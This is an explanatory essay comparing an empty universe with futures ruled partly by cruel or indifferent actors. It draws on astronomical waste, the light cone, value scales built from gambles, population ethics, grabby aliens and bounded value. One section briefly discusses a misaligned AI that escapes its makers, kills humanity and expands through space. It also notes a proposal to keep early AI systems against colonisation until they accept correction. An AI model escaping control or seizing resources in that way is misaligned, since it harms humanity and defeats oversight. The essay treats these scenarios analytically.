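# How to compare an empty cosmos with one partly ruled by bad actors

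## Which futures are being compared, and how is their value measured?

If civilisation survives and spreads through space, most conscious experience may occur far from Earth and long after this century. Philosophers who study the long-term future therefore compare whole futures and ask how good or bad each would be. They usually treat extinction, which might leave the reachable universe with nobody in it, as the benchmark for disaster. It is harder to compare that empty universe with one in which someone cruel, or indifferent to suffering, holds some or all of the power. The answer affects how to divide effort between preventing extinction and influencing who ends up in charge.

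One future to compare is that a ruler you think wicked comes to control everything that life from Earth could ever reach. The other is that all of it stays empty. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, argues that the empty future is worse. A person's CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be. The essay claims that almost anyone, including Russia's president, would on such reflection want a world full of flourishing people. It would then be foolish to keep such a person from power if doing so greatly increased the risk that the universe ends up "basically empty". One reader replied that they considered Putin with artificial general intelligence worse than extinction. This disagreement is partly about psychology, but two people who agreed on every detail of what the ruler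 would do could still disagree about whether an empty universe would be better, because they weigh the resulting suffering differently.

### Where the question came from

The question comes from Nick Bostrom's short paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and a spacefaring civilisation could use it to support happy lives. Bostrom assumed that each of the roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, our local collection of galaxies, could sustain 10^10 people, so that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed. (An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.) Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can now influence lasts years or decades, so a cut of one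 percentage point in existential risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. The argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom called this assumption weak, meaning undemanding, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably secure at least the minimum conditions for a worthwhile life. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* notes that the phrase later came to cover failed or flawed expansion as well as delay.

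A civilisation able to provide good lives might not choose to. *CEV: a utilitarian critique* raised the possibility that a future run on humanity's reflective values would contain far more suffering than one in which an AI turned everything into paperclips. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which tells altruists to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes that assumption with the example of a dictator whose regime never ends. Such a world could be maximally good, maximally bad or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wanted. If so, it is not enough to sort futures into catastrophes and the rest.

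### The light cone and who holds it

The expansion of space is speeding up, so a signal sent today towards a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive. On a map that stretches along with the galaxies, a ship moving at speed v covers a distance R = ∫ v/a(t) dt, where a(t) is the scale of space at time t relative to today. Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, each further billion years of travel adds less to R, which approaches a limit. For light that leaves Earth now, the limit is 16.5 billion light years. Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), calls the sphere within that distance the affectable universe. Other writers call it our light cone, after the shape that outgoing light traces on a diagram of space and time.

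The reachable region holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those now observable. Ord puts the number of stars in it between 10^21 and 10^23, and Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) uses 10^22. These figures assume travel at close to the speed of light and the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter, since volume grows with the cube of distance. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the volume.

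Whoever settles the region first may keep it. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the initial periods of settlement will capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. These periods could begin within years or decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth. Distance would then protect whoever holds the resources. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to learn of it and prepare a response. Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* considers the case where defence is also easier than attack across such distances. Each settlement could then govern itself in peace, but outsiders could not stop one that created suffering on an enormous scale.

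Expansion also cuts settlers off from home. Ord calculates that a ship that has gone more than half the maximum distance can neither return nor send a signal back, and that seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that point. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) compares settling the far regions, as seen from the home galaxy, to settling the interior of a black hole. Nobody at home could learn what had happened to such a colony or correct it, so much would depend on the values and rules that the ships carried when they left.

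In writing on the long-term future, lock-in means a state of values, institutions or resource ownership that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A permanent world government would be an example. Early decisions about the legal rights of digital minds, or about who may claim other star systems, could also cause lock-in. Physics makes lock-in of ownership plausible, but doesn't guarantee that the owners' aims will last. A tyrant's heirs could keep every galaxy the tyrant seized but use them for purposes the tyrant would have hated. Ord points out that over billions of years a civilisation's values might drift until something very different had taken its place, and that it is unclear whether this would be for better or worse.

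### Two ways for a cosmos to be empty

A war or an engineered disease might kill everyone and leave only lifeless planets and stars, with no successor of any kind. An AI with alien goals might also destroy humanity, but then expand through space. *Losing the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where shells enclose all the stars and harvest their energy, and "nobody and nothing is happy about this". That cosmos would be full of activity, and perhaps of engineering beyond human ability, but it would contain no conscious experience.

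The expectation that the machinery would feel nothing rests on an argument about efficiency. Evolution happened to find pleasure and pain as a way of steering behaviour, but there are other ways. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had neither and would not have played better with them. An AI that redesigned itself would have little reason to keep or add consciousness unless it valued consciousness for its own sake. *Losing the Future* offers this as a guess, and puts the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 per cent. If the machines do have feelings, their cosmos is not empty, and its value depends on what they feel.

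Both a lifeless cosmos and one full of machines that feel nothing count as empty, because neither contains any flourishing or suffering. They may still differ in what can happen later, since a lifeless galaxy stays open to whoever evolves or arrives there.

### A scale made of gambles

To decide how large a risk of a dreadful future is worth running, we need to know how much worse it is than the alternatives. *No Easy Eutopia* assigns values to futures by comparing them with gambles. Extinction, meaning the death of all humans with no morally valuable successor, has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, rather than the best imaginable. Reaching it would take exceptional luck and effort. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible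 future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, because the gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Anyone who prefers a guaranteed future to this gamble values that future above 0.1.

Futures worse than extinction have negative values, and the same method finds those values, with extinction as the guaranteed option. The gamble gives a probability q of the bad future and 1 − q of the best feasible one. If q makes the gamble exactly as good as extinction, the bad future is worth −(1 − q)/q. That is −1 when q is one half, and −10,000 when q is 1 in 10,001. Forethought uses both values to illustrate how differently moral views can rate the worst feasible future.

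These numbers measure a future's value, not its population, so a future with half as many happy people as the best feasible one is worth 0.5 only on some moral views. Forethought's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, living on Earth or not far beyond it. In the same illustration, this utopia scores 0.8 on views that cap total value and 0.0001 on a view that doesn't.

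For the scale to work, a moral view has to satisfy the conditions John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out for expected utility theory. It must rank any two prospects or count them as equal (completeness), and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C (transitivity). Given a good, a middling and a bad prospect, some mixture of the good and the bad must be exactly as good as the middling one (continuity). Mixing the same further outcome into two prospects, at the same probability, must not reverse their order (independence). These conditions don't require consequentialism, since a person can rank outcomes this way and still think it wrong to bring about the better one by murder.

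However, some views that matter a good deal for the case of the tyrant do not fit this scale. A person who finds a cosmos of great art and great cruelty incomparable with an empty one rejects completeness. A person who gives extra weight to the worst that could happen may reject independence. A person who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture rejects continuity, because they consider a gamble with even the slightest chance of a future with torture worse than extinction, and no value of q will make the two equally good. The scale breaks down more completely for someone who thinks that only suffering counts. For them, the best feasible future is at most as good as an empty cosmos, so 0 and 1 mark the same point and the scale has no unit.

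### The simplest accounting

The plainest way to put a future on this scale is to ask what its resources go to. Let g be the good share, the fraction of accessible resources that produces flourishing, and b the bad share, the fraction that produces suffering. The rest is neutral. Let r be the exchange rate, the number of units of happiness that it takes to outweigh one equal unit of suffering. If every resource in the good share goes to the best possible use, and every resource in the bad share to the worst, then

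value = g − (r × b).

A future is better than an empty cosmos when g is larger than r times b.

Three futures show how the formula behaves. In the empty cosmos, g and b are both 0, so the value is 0. In a half-good cosmos, settlers devote half of all resources to flourishing and leave the other half idle, which gives a value of 0.5 at any exchange rate. In the third future, adapted from a comment on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a selfish ruler mothballs nearly everything in reach in order to live longer, and keeps only a small zone of activity where other people live and die at the ruler's whim. If this zone uses 1 per cent of resources, and all of that goes to suffering, the mothballed cosmos is worth −0.01 × r. A zone of that size, about 200 million galaxies' worth, is far bigger than the commenter had in mind.

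For any positive r, the half-good cosmos ranks first, the empty one second and the mothballed one last, but how much worse the mothballed cosmos is than the empty one depends on r. Suppose the only alternative to certain emptiness is a gamble that leads to the half-good cosmos with probability p and to the mothballed cosmos otherwise. The gamble is exactly as good as emptiness when 0.5 × p = 0.01 × r × (1 − p).

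| Exchange rate | Value of the mothballed cosmos | Chance of the half-good cosmos needed to match emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | about 2% |
| 100 | −1 | about 67% |
| 10,000 | −100 | about 99.5% |

Two people can agree about everything the selfish ruler would do and still disagree about whether to take the gamble. A person with an exchange rate of 1 would accept a 95 per cent chance of the selfish ruler for a 5 per cent chance of the half-good cosmos, while a person with a rate of 10,000 would refuse even if the chance of the half-good cosmos were 99 per cent.

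Critics dispute nearly every part of the formula. Using a single number r assumes that happiness and suffering trade off at one finite rate, however much of each there is. Measuring value by the good share assumes that value is linear, so that putting twice the resources to the same good use yields twice the value. On a bounded view, total value instead approaches a ceiling, a floor or both. The formula also makes the strong assumption that resources are used with maximal efficiency. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the best uses of resources probably achieve far more than almost any others. If so, a galaxy of ordinary contented lives would add much less to the total than its share suggests. Likewise, suffering that arises as a by-product would be less than a ruler could cause on purpose with the same resources.

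Subtracting one total from the other also ignores how the good and the bad are related, such as whether the happy people own the miserable ones. Forethought suggests that a future's value may be more like a product of many factors, so that one serious flaw would remove most of it. The formula also gives each share a single figure for all time, which suits a locked-in future better than one that keeps changing.

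Finally, the formula gives an empty cosmos a value of 0 because there is nothing in it to count, whereas the scale assigns 0 to extinction by stipulation. The two zeros match only if an empty cosmos is neutral in value and the cosmos would stay empty after humanity died out.

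## Is an empty cosmos neutral, and would it stay empty?

Extinction would end the lives of everyone then alive and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. We can judge the prevention on its own by imagining that everybody now living reaches a contented old age but nobody has any more children. In a little over a century the Earth would have no people, though nobody would have died early. Some philosophers think this would be among the worst things that could happen, while others think it would involve no loss at all.

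### The harm to people now alive

Nearly every moral view counts killing everyone alive as bad. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a rough estimate of the years of life that would be lost. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of about 247 billion years. Lewis assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, and a programme costing a billion dollars a year that would lower this risk to 0.99 per cent. The programme would save a year of life for about $9,200. That is worse than the best global health charities achieve, but better than rich countries get from extra spending on health care. So a person who gives no weight to future people can still think extinction well worth preventing.

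For someone who does count the unborn, the deaths are a tiny part of the loss. The 247 billion years come to about 3.5 billion full lifetimes. By Bostrom's estimate, delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster by less than a thousandth of a second means losing that many potential lives.

### Does anyone lose by never being born?

The total view measures an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, so fifty happy years for a new person count for as much as fifty more happy years for someone who already exists. An empty cosmos still scores 0, but that is a great loss compared with a good future people could have had. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the bigger difference was between the two wars, because civilisation might have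 only just begun, whereas most people think it is between peace and the war with survivors. The main objection to the total view, which Parfit himself named the Repugnant Conclusion, is that it implies a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent ones.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Jan Narveson, whose papers of 1967 and 1973 did much to start the modern debate, favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating happy people. Someone who never exists has no interests and no complaint. If that is right, nobody loses anything in the childless world.

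Parfit's non-identity problem is the standard reply. Who gets born depends on which people meet and when they conceive, so any large change in policy or power eventually leads to an entirely different population. Suppose a tyrant takes over, and a thousand years later the tyrant's subjects have cramped lives that are still just worth living. Under a free government, other people would have existed instead, with far better lives. The subjects are no worse off under the tyrant, because they would not otherwise have existed. A person who sees no loss in an empty cosmos for Narveson's reason will therefore struggle to say what is wrong with the tyrant's cosmos. To avoid this problem, one reader of Lewis's estimate suggested comparing whole populations, or people in corresponding positions, rather than particular individuals. But then the view no longer rests on harm to anyone in particular.

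Person-affecting views also differ over who counts. Some count only people alive now, which makes preventing extinction less urgent the later it would strike, because fewer of those people would still be alive. Others count everyone who will exist regardless of the choice. On these views, as Lewis points out, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer still does harm.

Many people think a couple would do wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live briefly and in agony, but that a couple who could have a happy child may decline. Teruji Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, defines the procreation asymmetry as the view that we ought to avoid creating additional bad lives but have no requirement to create additional good ones. It is hard to explain why misery should count against creating someone if happiness doesn't count in favour. Johann Frick's *Conditional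 Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) compares this to promising. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. Similarly, we have reason to ensure that if a person exists, their life goes well. Creating a miserable person breaks this standard, while creating nobody satisfies it.

An empty cosmos fully satisfies the asymmetry, and any realistic future will violate it somewhere. A commenter on Lewis's estimate concluded that someone fully committed to the asymmetry should want extinction to become more likely. That conclusion depends on whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones. On one version of the asymmetry they can't, and a future's value is −(r × b), the exchange rate times the share of resources that produces suffering. On a milder version, happy lives can cancel out miserable ones but add nothing beyond that,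 so the value is the lower of g − (r × b) and 0. The table applies both versions, and the total view, to the half-good cosmos (with 1 per cent of its resources now producing suffering) and to the selfish ruler's mothballed cosmos, at an exchange rate of 1.

| View | Empty cosmos | Half-good cosmos with 1% suffering | Mothballed cosmos with 1% suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
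| Asymmetry, happy lives can cancel miserable ones | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Asymmetry, happy lives never count | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The bottom row is hard to accept. It ranks a civilisation that devotes half the cosmos to flourishing equal to a ruler who devotes none of it to flourishing, because the two contain equal amounts of suffering. The milder version avoids this, but a person who holds it could be indifferent between the half-good cosmos and an empty one. These figures leave out the harm to people alive today. They also use the asymmetry to rank outcomes, although many of its defenders apply it only to duties.

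Uncertainty makes the comparison harder still, because anything that makes survival more likely creates both a chance of many happy lives and a chance of many wretched ones. Thomas works out principles that reduce such a choice to simpler ones, first by removing the uncertainty and then by considering one person at a time. A supporter of the asymmetry needs something like these principles before drawing any conclusion about extinction.

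David Benatar goes further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), arguing that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is there to miss it. He points out that we feel sorry for people who suffer in a distant country, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. On this view, coming into existence is never a benefit overall, and a life containing any pain is worse than never existing. An empty cosmos would then be the best attainable state, and a perfect inhabited one could only equal it. Critics reply that Benatar applies two standards, because if the absence of pain can be good with nobody there, the absence of pleasure should be able to be bad. Most people also see the conclusion that a pinprick outweighs a lifetime of happiness as a reason to doubt the premises.

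None of these views puts an empty cosmos below zero. What they dispute is whether any future can rise above it.

### Animals and successors on Earth

Even Earth wouldn't be empty after human extinction, because wild animals would remain. One critic of Lewis's estimate put their current number at between 10^13 and 10^22, and argued that most of them have bad lives. If so, a planet without people has negative value. A reply in the same discussion was that farming destroys so much habitat that people may reduce the total number of animals, so human extinction could increase animal suffering, perhaps for another 100 million years. This matters a good deal in a comparison with a future confined to Earth, but very little in a comparison with a future spanning billions of galaxies.

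The remaining animals might also give rise to another civilisation. Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) quotes an exchange between Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill suggested that 90 per cent was a reasonable estimate both for the chance that another technologically capable species would evolve here and for the chance that aliens would settle the star systems humans would have settled. Ord thought it more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe, but called the presence of others quite plausible.

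### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to estimate how many other civilisations there are. The paper defines "grabby" civilisations as ones that expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and lose territory only to one another.

The model assumes that life must evolve through n hard steps, each of which takes much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If step i takes an average time aᵢ, the chance that all n happen in order by time T is roughly Tⁿ/(n! × a₁ × … × aₙ), so it grows as Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. On the rare planets where every step happens in time, the steps tend to fall at even intervals, however hard each was. With even spacing, the roughly 1.1 billion years left in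 Earth's 5.4-billion-year habitable window suggest about four hard steps, while the appearance of life within about 0.4 billion years suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate.

This makes humans look strangely early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the sun, some will last two thousand times as long, and the power law makes advanced life much more likely on their planets. Unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today. Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen before that happens.

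Besides the number of hard steps, the model needs a birth rate and a speed. Hanson and colleagues set the birth rate by assuming that our date is typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations arise. They infer a high speed from the fact that we see none, because slow expanders would look large in our sky long before they reached us, whereas those travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after their light did. On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we would meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, which is at most about 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. If the model is right, others will take nearly all of the region that light from Earth could reach, whatever humans do.

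The inference about speed depends on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving signs that current surveys could detect. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

A deeper problem is how to reason from our own existence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares two approaches. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were randomly drawn from all possible observers, which favours worlds with many observers like us. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were drawn only from observers who actually exist, which favours worlds where observers like us are typical. With the same middling starting assumptions, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1 per cent under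 the first and about 85 per cent under the second.

Hanson and colleagues implicitly use self-sampling, so the Center on Long-Term Risk result contradicts theirs. That result could reverse if planets around long-lived red dwarf stars can certainly support advanced life, because self-sampling would then also make it likely that we have expanding neighbours. Expanding civilisations prevent observers like us from arising, so the self-indication assumption gives extra weight to worlds where few civilisations ever expand. In one of the worlds that fit the evidence best, only about 2.5 per cent of civilisations like ours go on to expand. Anyone who expects many neighbours on these grounds should also doubt that humanity would have used the region itself.

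### If others would take our place

Riché combines two hypotheses. According to the "civ-saturation hypothesis", spacefaring civilisations will claim most of the resources that humanity could have claimed, whether or not humanity expands. According to the "civ-similarity hypothesis", those civilisations would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as humanity would. Together they make up the existence neutrality hypothesis. If it is true, people who want the long-term future to go well should care little about whether humanity creates a spacefaring civilisation, and much more about how good that civilisation would be.

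The arithmetic is simple. Let s be the share of our region that others would later settle if we vanished, and k the value they would get from each unit of resources, as a multiple of what we would get. If our own future would be good, the fraction of its value that extinction destroys is

loss = 1 − (s × k).

If others would settle half the region and do as well there as we would, half of the loss remains. If they would do half as well, three-quarters remains, and if they would do twice as well, none does. If they would do as much harm there as we would have done good, the loss grows to one and a half times its original size, because our survival would also have kept them out.

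| Value others get per unit, relative to ours (k) | Loss if they settle 50% | Loss if they settle 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.68 (a gain) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.84 |

The 84 per cent is Riché's best estimate, which *The convergent path to the stars* (2025) reuses. It relies on evidential decision theory, in which people consider what their choice indicates about the choices of others like them. In a vast enough universe there may be exact copies of you, who will choose whatever you choose. Far more of these copies live in worlds crowded with civilisations than in nearly empty ones, so your choice matters more if the world is crowded. This is a reason to act as if other civilisations were common, but it is not evidence that they are. Someone who counts only the effects they cause has no such reason, and may side with Ord. The formula also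 ignores delay. Others might arrive billions of years after we would have, when many stars have burned out.

*The convergent path to the stars* argues for the similarity hypothesis from a principle of mediocrity. Without information that distinguishes us from other spacefaring civilisations, we should expect them to do about as well as we would. It then describes a series of contests in which the winners take most of the prize, between biochemistries, planets, species, regions, states, companies and finally the few people who shape the first superintelligent machines. The survivors should be less varied than aliens in general. The essay does not review the arguments against its claim. An obvious objection is that these contests select for speed, power and economic success, so they are much weaker evidence about whether the winners care if other beings suffer.

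We also have some evidence about humans, but the earlier writers Riché quotes disagree about what it implies. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that what we would value on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so human descendants are more likely to share those values. Brian Tomasik thinks humans may be unusually compassionate, but notes that minds resembling ours could also suffer more, in ways we would recognise. Anthony DiGiovanni weighs humanity's record of extending moral concern beyond the tribe against factory farming and genocide, and notes that we have a sample of one. Nobody has a good estimate of k in the formula, and we don't even know whether it is positive or negative.

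A commenter on Riché's essay wouldn't count on aliens unless a perfect theory of consciousness showed that they were conscious, because they might otherwise fill the universe with activity that nobody experiences. Riché replies that if consciousness affects behaviour, evolution probably favoured it elsewhere too. If it doesn't, the fact that we are conscious is no reason to expect our artificial descendants to be. This reply makes aliens look less different from our descendants, but partly by making it less certain that our descendants will be conscious.

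### Why a spreading AI is different from simple extinction

An engineered plague that killed everyone would leave the galaxies open to whoever came next, whereas a misaligned AI that killed everyone and then expanded would occupy them itself. Suppose again that others would settle half the region and do as well as we would. If our own good future has a value of 1, extinction by plague is worth 0.5. A future in which the AI fills the region with machines that feel nothing is worth 0, which is as far below extinction by plague as that is below our good future.

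One reader asked Riché whether releasing a misaligned AI was roughly equivalent to letting another civilisation take over. Riché answered that humanity and the aliens should both be seen as random draws from the civilisations that could reach space, and that aliens have a chance of aligning their own AI. An AI that has escaped its makers is a draw that has already turned out badly. Riché therefore suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against colonising space, which developers could remove later if the systems turned out to accept correction.

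The comparison reverses if the others would do more harm than good. An unfeeling AI would then protect the region from them, and simple extinction would be the worse outcome.

The same reasoning applies to human rulers, because a tyrant who takes the galaxies also keeps others out. Suppose others would settle half the region and use it as well as the people of the half-good cosmos, who create value at half the maximum rate. Extinction is then worth 0.25. At an exchange rate of 1, the selfish ruler's mothballed cosmos is worth −0.01, or 0.26 less than extinction. Almost all of that gap comes from the galaxies the ruler leaves idle and denies to everyone else, and little comes from the ruler's cruelty.

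## How does value change with the share of the cosmos put to good use?

A decent civilisation might fill the Milky Way, make perfect use of it and never go further. Billions of stars would support excellent lives for billions of years, and the rest of the cosmos would stay empty. This future is close to the best feasible one on some moral views but barely better than an empty cosmos on others, because the views disagree about how value grows as more resources go to good use.

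### Linear views

The total view is the standard example of a linear view, since a second galaxy of happy lives adds exactly as much value as the first. Linear views are also separable, which means you can divide the cosmos into large parcels, value each one without looking at the others, and add up the results.

About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view a perfect Milky Way has one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* adds the condition that nobody else would have put the other galaxies to extremely good use. A one-in-ten-billion chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is then twice as valuable as a guaranteed perfect Milky Way. Someone could accept that ranking and still think it wrong to take the gamble.

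Value could also grow faster or slower than resources. If each new galaxy added more value than the last, it would be worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster, which few people would believe. Value could instead keep growing, but more and more slowly. If it rose with the square root of resources, a perfect Milky Way would be worth about 1/141,000 of the best feasible future. Forethought sets such views aside because they still favour gambles on small chances of enormous futures and also give up separability.

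Even a person who values happiness linearly might not value resources linearly. According to a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, a utilitarian with a galaxy's resources might try to create infinite value or bargain with anyone simulating our world. They would try the most promising routes first, so each further galaxy would add less value. Even so, the future would have to serve some very unusual purpose to come near the top of the scale.

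### How much better are the best uses than the likely ones?

On a linear view, filling the cosmos with happy people falls far short of the best outcome if some other use of the same matter and energy would be far better. *Beyond Existential Risk*, the later paper from Forethought, calls whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If only the quality of experience matters, valorium might be a computer that generates intense pleasure using as little energy as possible. "Extremity of the best" is the claim that valorium is far better than almost everything else a future civilisation is likely to produce.

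The exact version of the claim covers the uses people might actually make of resources, weighted by how likely each one is. It leaves out uses without positive value and those nearly as good as the best, meaning at least 90 per cent as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is that the average value of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average for the very best uses. If that is true, the half-good cosmos, which devotes half its resources to flourishing, might be worth less than 0.0005 rather than 0.5.

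Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but it doesn't follow that almost every likely arrangement is, because which arrangements are likely depends on what future people choose to make. Forethought gives the example of cars, which General Motors reliably makes even though almost no arrangement of metal is a working car.

Some evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote of an ecstasy in love so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it, and Dostoevsky described the moments before an epileptic seizure in similar terms, though both were probably exaggerating. In a survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, which Forethought cites, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. In a Pareto distribution, which often describes large fortunes,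 the chance that the top value is at least twice the second is 2^−α, where a smaller α means more extreme values at the top. A chance above one half requires an α below 1, and with no upper limit the average of such a distribution would be infinite. However, the answers depend on how well people can compare remembered feelings numerically, which nobody can check.

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, gives a reason to expect smaller differences. Under the Weber–Fechner law, which roughly describes how we perceive light, sound and weight, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation, so making it a thousand times stronger adds only about ten times that amount. Pleasant feelings may follow the same rule. Both findings could be true if the rule holds within each kind of experience but the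 kinds differ enormously. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

People's choices suggest that the best possible experiences aren't thousands of times better than the best familiar ones. Suppose you could have either a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten neutral years. If you prefer the guarantee, you implicitly rate the best possible experience at less than a thousand times as good as the best you have known. In a version without risk, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral years for the rest of the decade. If you still prefer the ten good years, you implicitly rate the best possible experience at less than about 1,200 times as good.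 Forethought finds the ten good years better in both cases, or at least not clearly worse. But perhaps we can't imagine what we are turning down. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, not for the best experiences that are physically possible, so other minds might have much better ones.

The question is even harder if things other than experience matter. If beauty is valuable in itself, it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether the deepest possible appreciation of it is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

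Forethought's two papers treat this evidence differently. *No Easy Eutopia* considers large differences likely, and adds that uncertainty about them is enough to make the average depend heavily on the highest values. *Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic, and explains why this reasoning can go too far. Suppose you think the best uses are probably ten times better than typical ones but might be a thousand times better. If the larger possibility dominates your average because more is at stake, so should a small chance that they are a hundred thousand times better, or ten billion times. Unless your confidence falls faster than the stakes rise, the average has no limit. Agnosticism seems right, and it leaves the value of an ordinary happy galaxy uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more.

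### Putting a ceiling on value

The main complaint about linear views is that they make excellent but small futures look worthless. The common-sense utopia has a hundred billion free and happy people in one solar system. The reachable universe has around 10^22 stars, so on a linear view this utopia is worth about 10^−22 as much as the best feasible future. A 0.001 per cent chance of that future, with extinction otherwise, is worth about 10^17 times as much as the utopia. Most people think the guaranteed utopia is obviously better.

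A bounded view respects that judgement. Let x be the amount of good in a future, counted in common-sense utopias, and let the future's value be

f(x) = x / (x + ¼).

This illustrative curve gives the common-sense utopia a value of 0.8, the figure Forethought uses for views with a ceiling. Two such utopias are worth 0.89 and ten are worth 0.98. The rest of the reachable universe adds only the last 0.02. A perfect Milky Way is then worth almost as much as a perfect cosmos, and value depends mostly on whether anyone achieves a good future at all, however small.

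If that were all that mattered, a wide range of futures would be good. Forethought calls views "easygoing" if a wide range of futures comes close to the best, and "fussy" if almost none does. Linear views are fussy because, on these views, a future comes close to the best only if nearly all the available resources go to nearly the best use. Whether bounded views are easygoing depends on how they treat suffering.

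### Two ways to add the good and the bad

From here on, let g and b stand for total amounts of good and bad, and not for shares of resources. A bounded view can combine them in two ways. Separate aggregation applies the curve to each total and then adds the results:

value = f(g) + f(−b).

Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good first, and then applies the curve once:

value = f(g − b).

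On a symmetric view, the curve for bad things mirrors the curve for good things, so f(−b) = −f(b). Suppose one future has ten units of good and one of bad, and another has five units of good and nothing bad. On separate aggregation, the unit of bad lowers the mixed future's value from 0.98 to f(10) − f(1) = 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, far below the pure future's 0.95. On joint aggregation, it lowers the mixed future's value only to f(9) = 0.97, which is still slightly above 0.95.

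At cosmic scale, separate aggregation is extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10^22 star systems and uses every one perfectly, except for one that someone has turned into the opposite of a common-sense utopia. The good systems are worth almost exactly 1 in total and the bad system −0.8, so the total is 0.2. Forethought points out that one part in 10^22 is enough to keep the future below half of its attainable value whenever a common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the ceiling.

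The symmetric separate view is about as fussy as a linear one, but it has different requirements. On a linear view, one ruined system would barely matter, but all the others would have to be put to excellent use. On the symmetric separate view, ten or twenty good systems would be enough, provided that nobody anywhere produced a system's worth of misery.

How bad a future is on this view also depends on what counts as one unit. In an otherwise perfect cosmos, every inhabitant might have one headache in a long and wonderful life. If the units are whole lives, this cosmos contains nothing bad. If the units are moments, the headaches across 10^22 systems add up to more misery than one tormented system could contain, and they reduce the total to about 0. It would be strange for the value of the cosmos to depend on the choice of unit.

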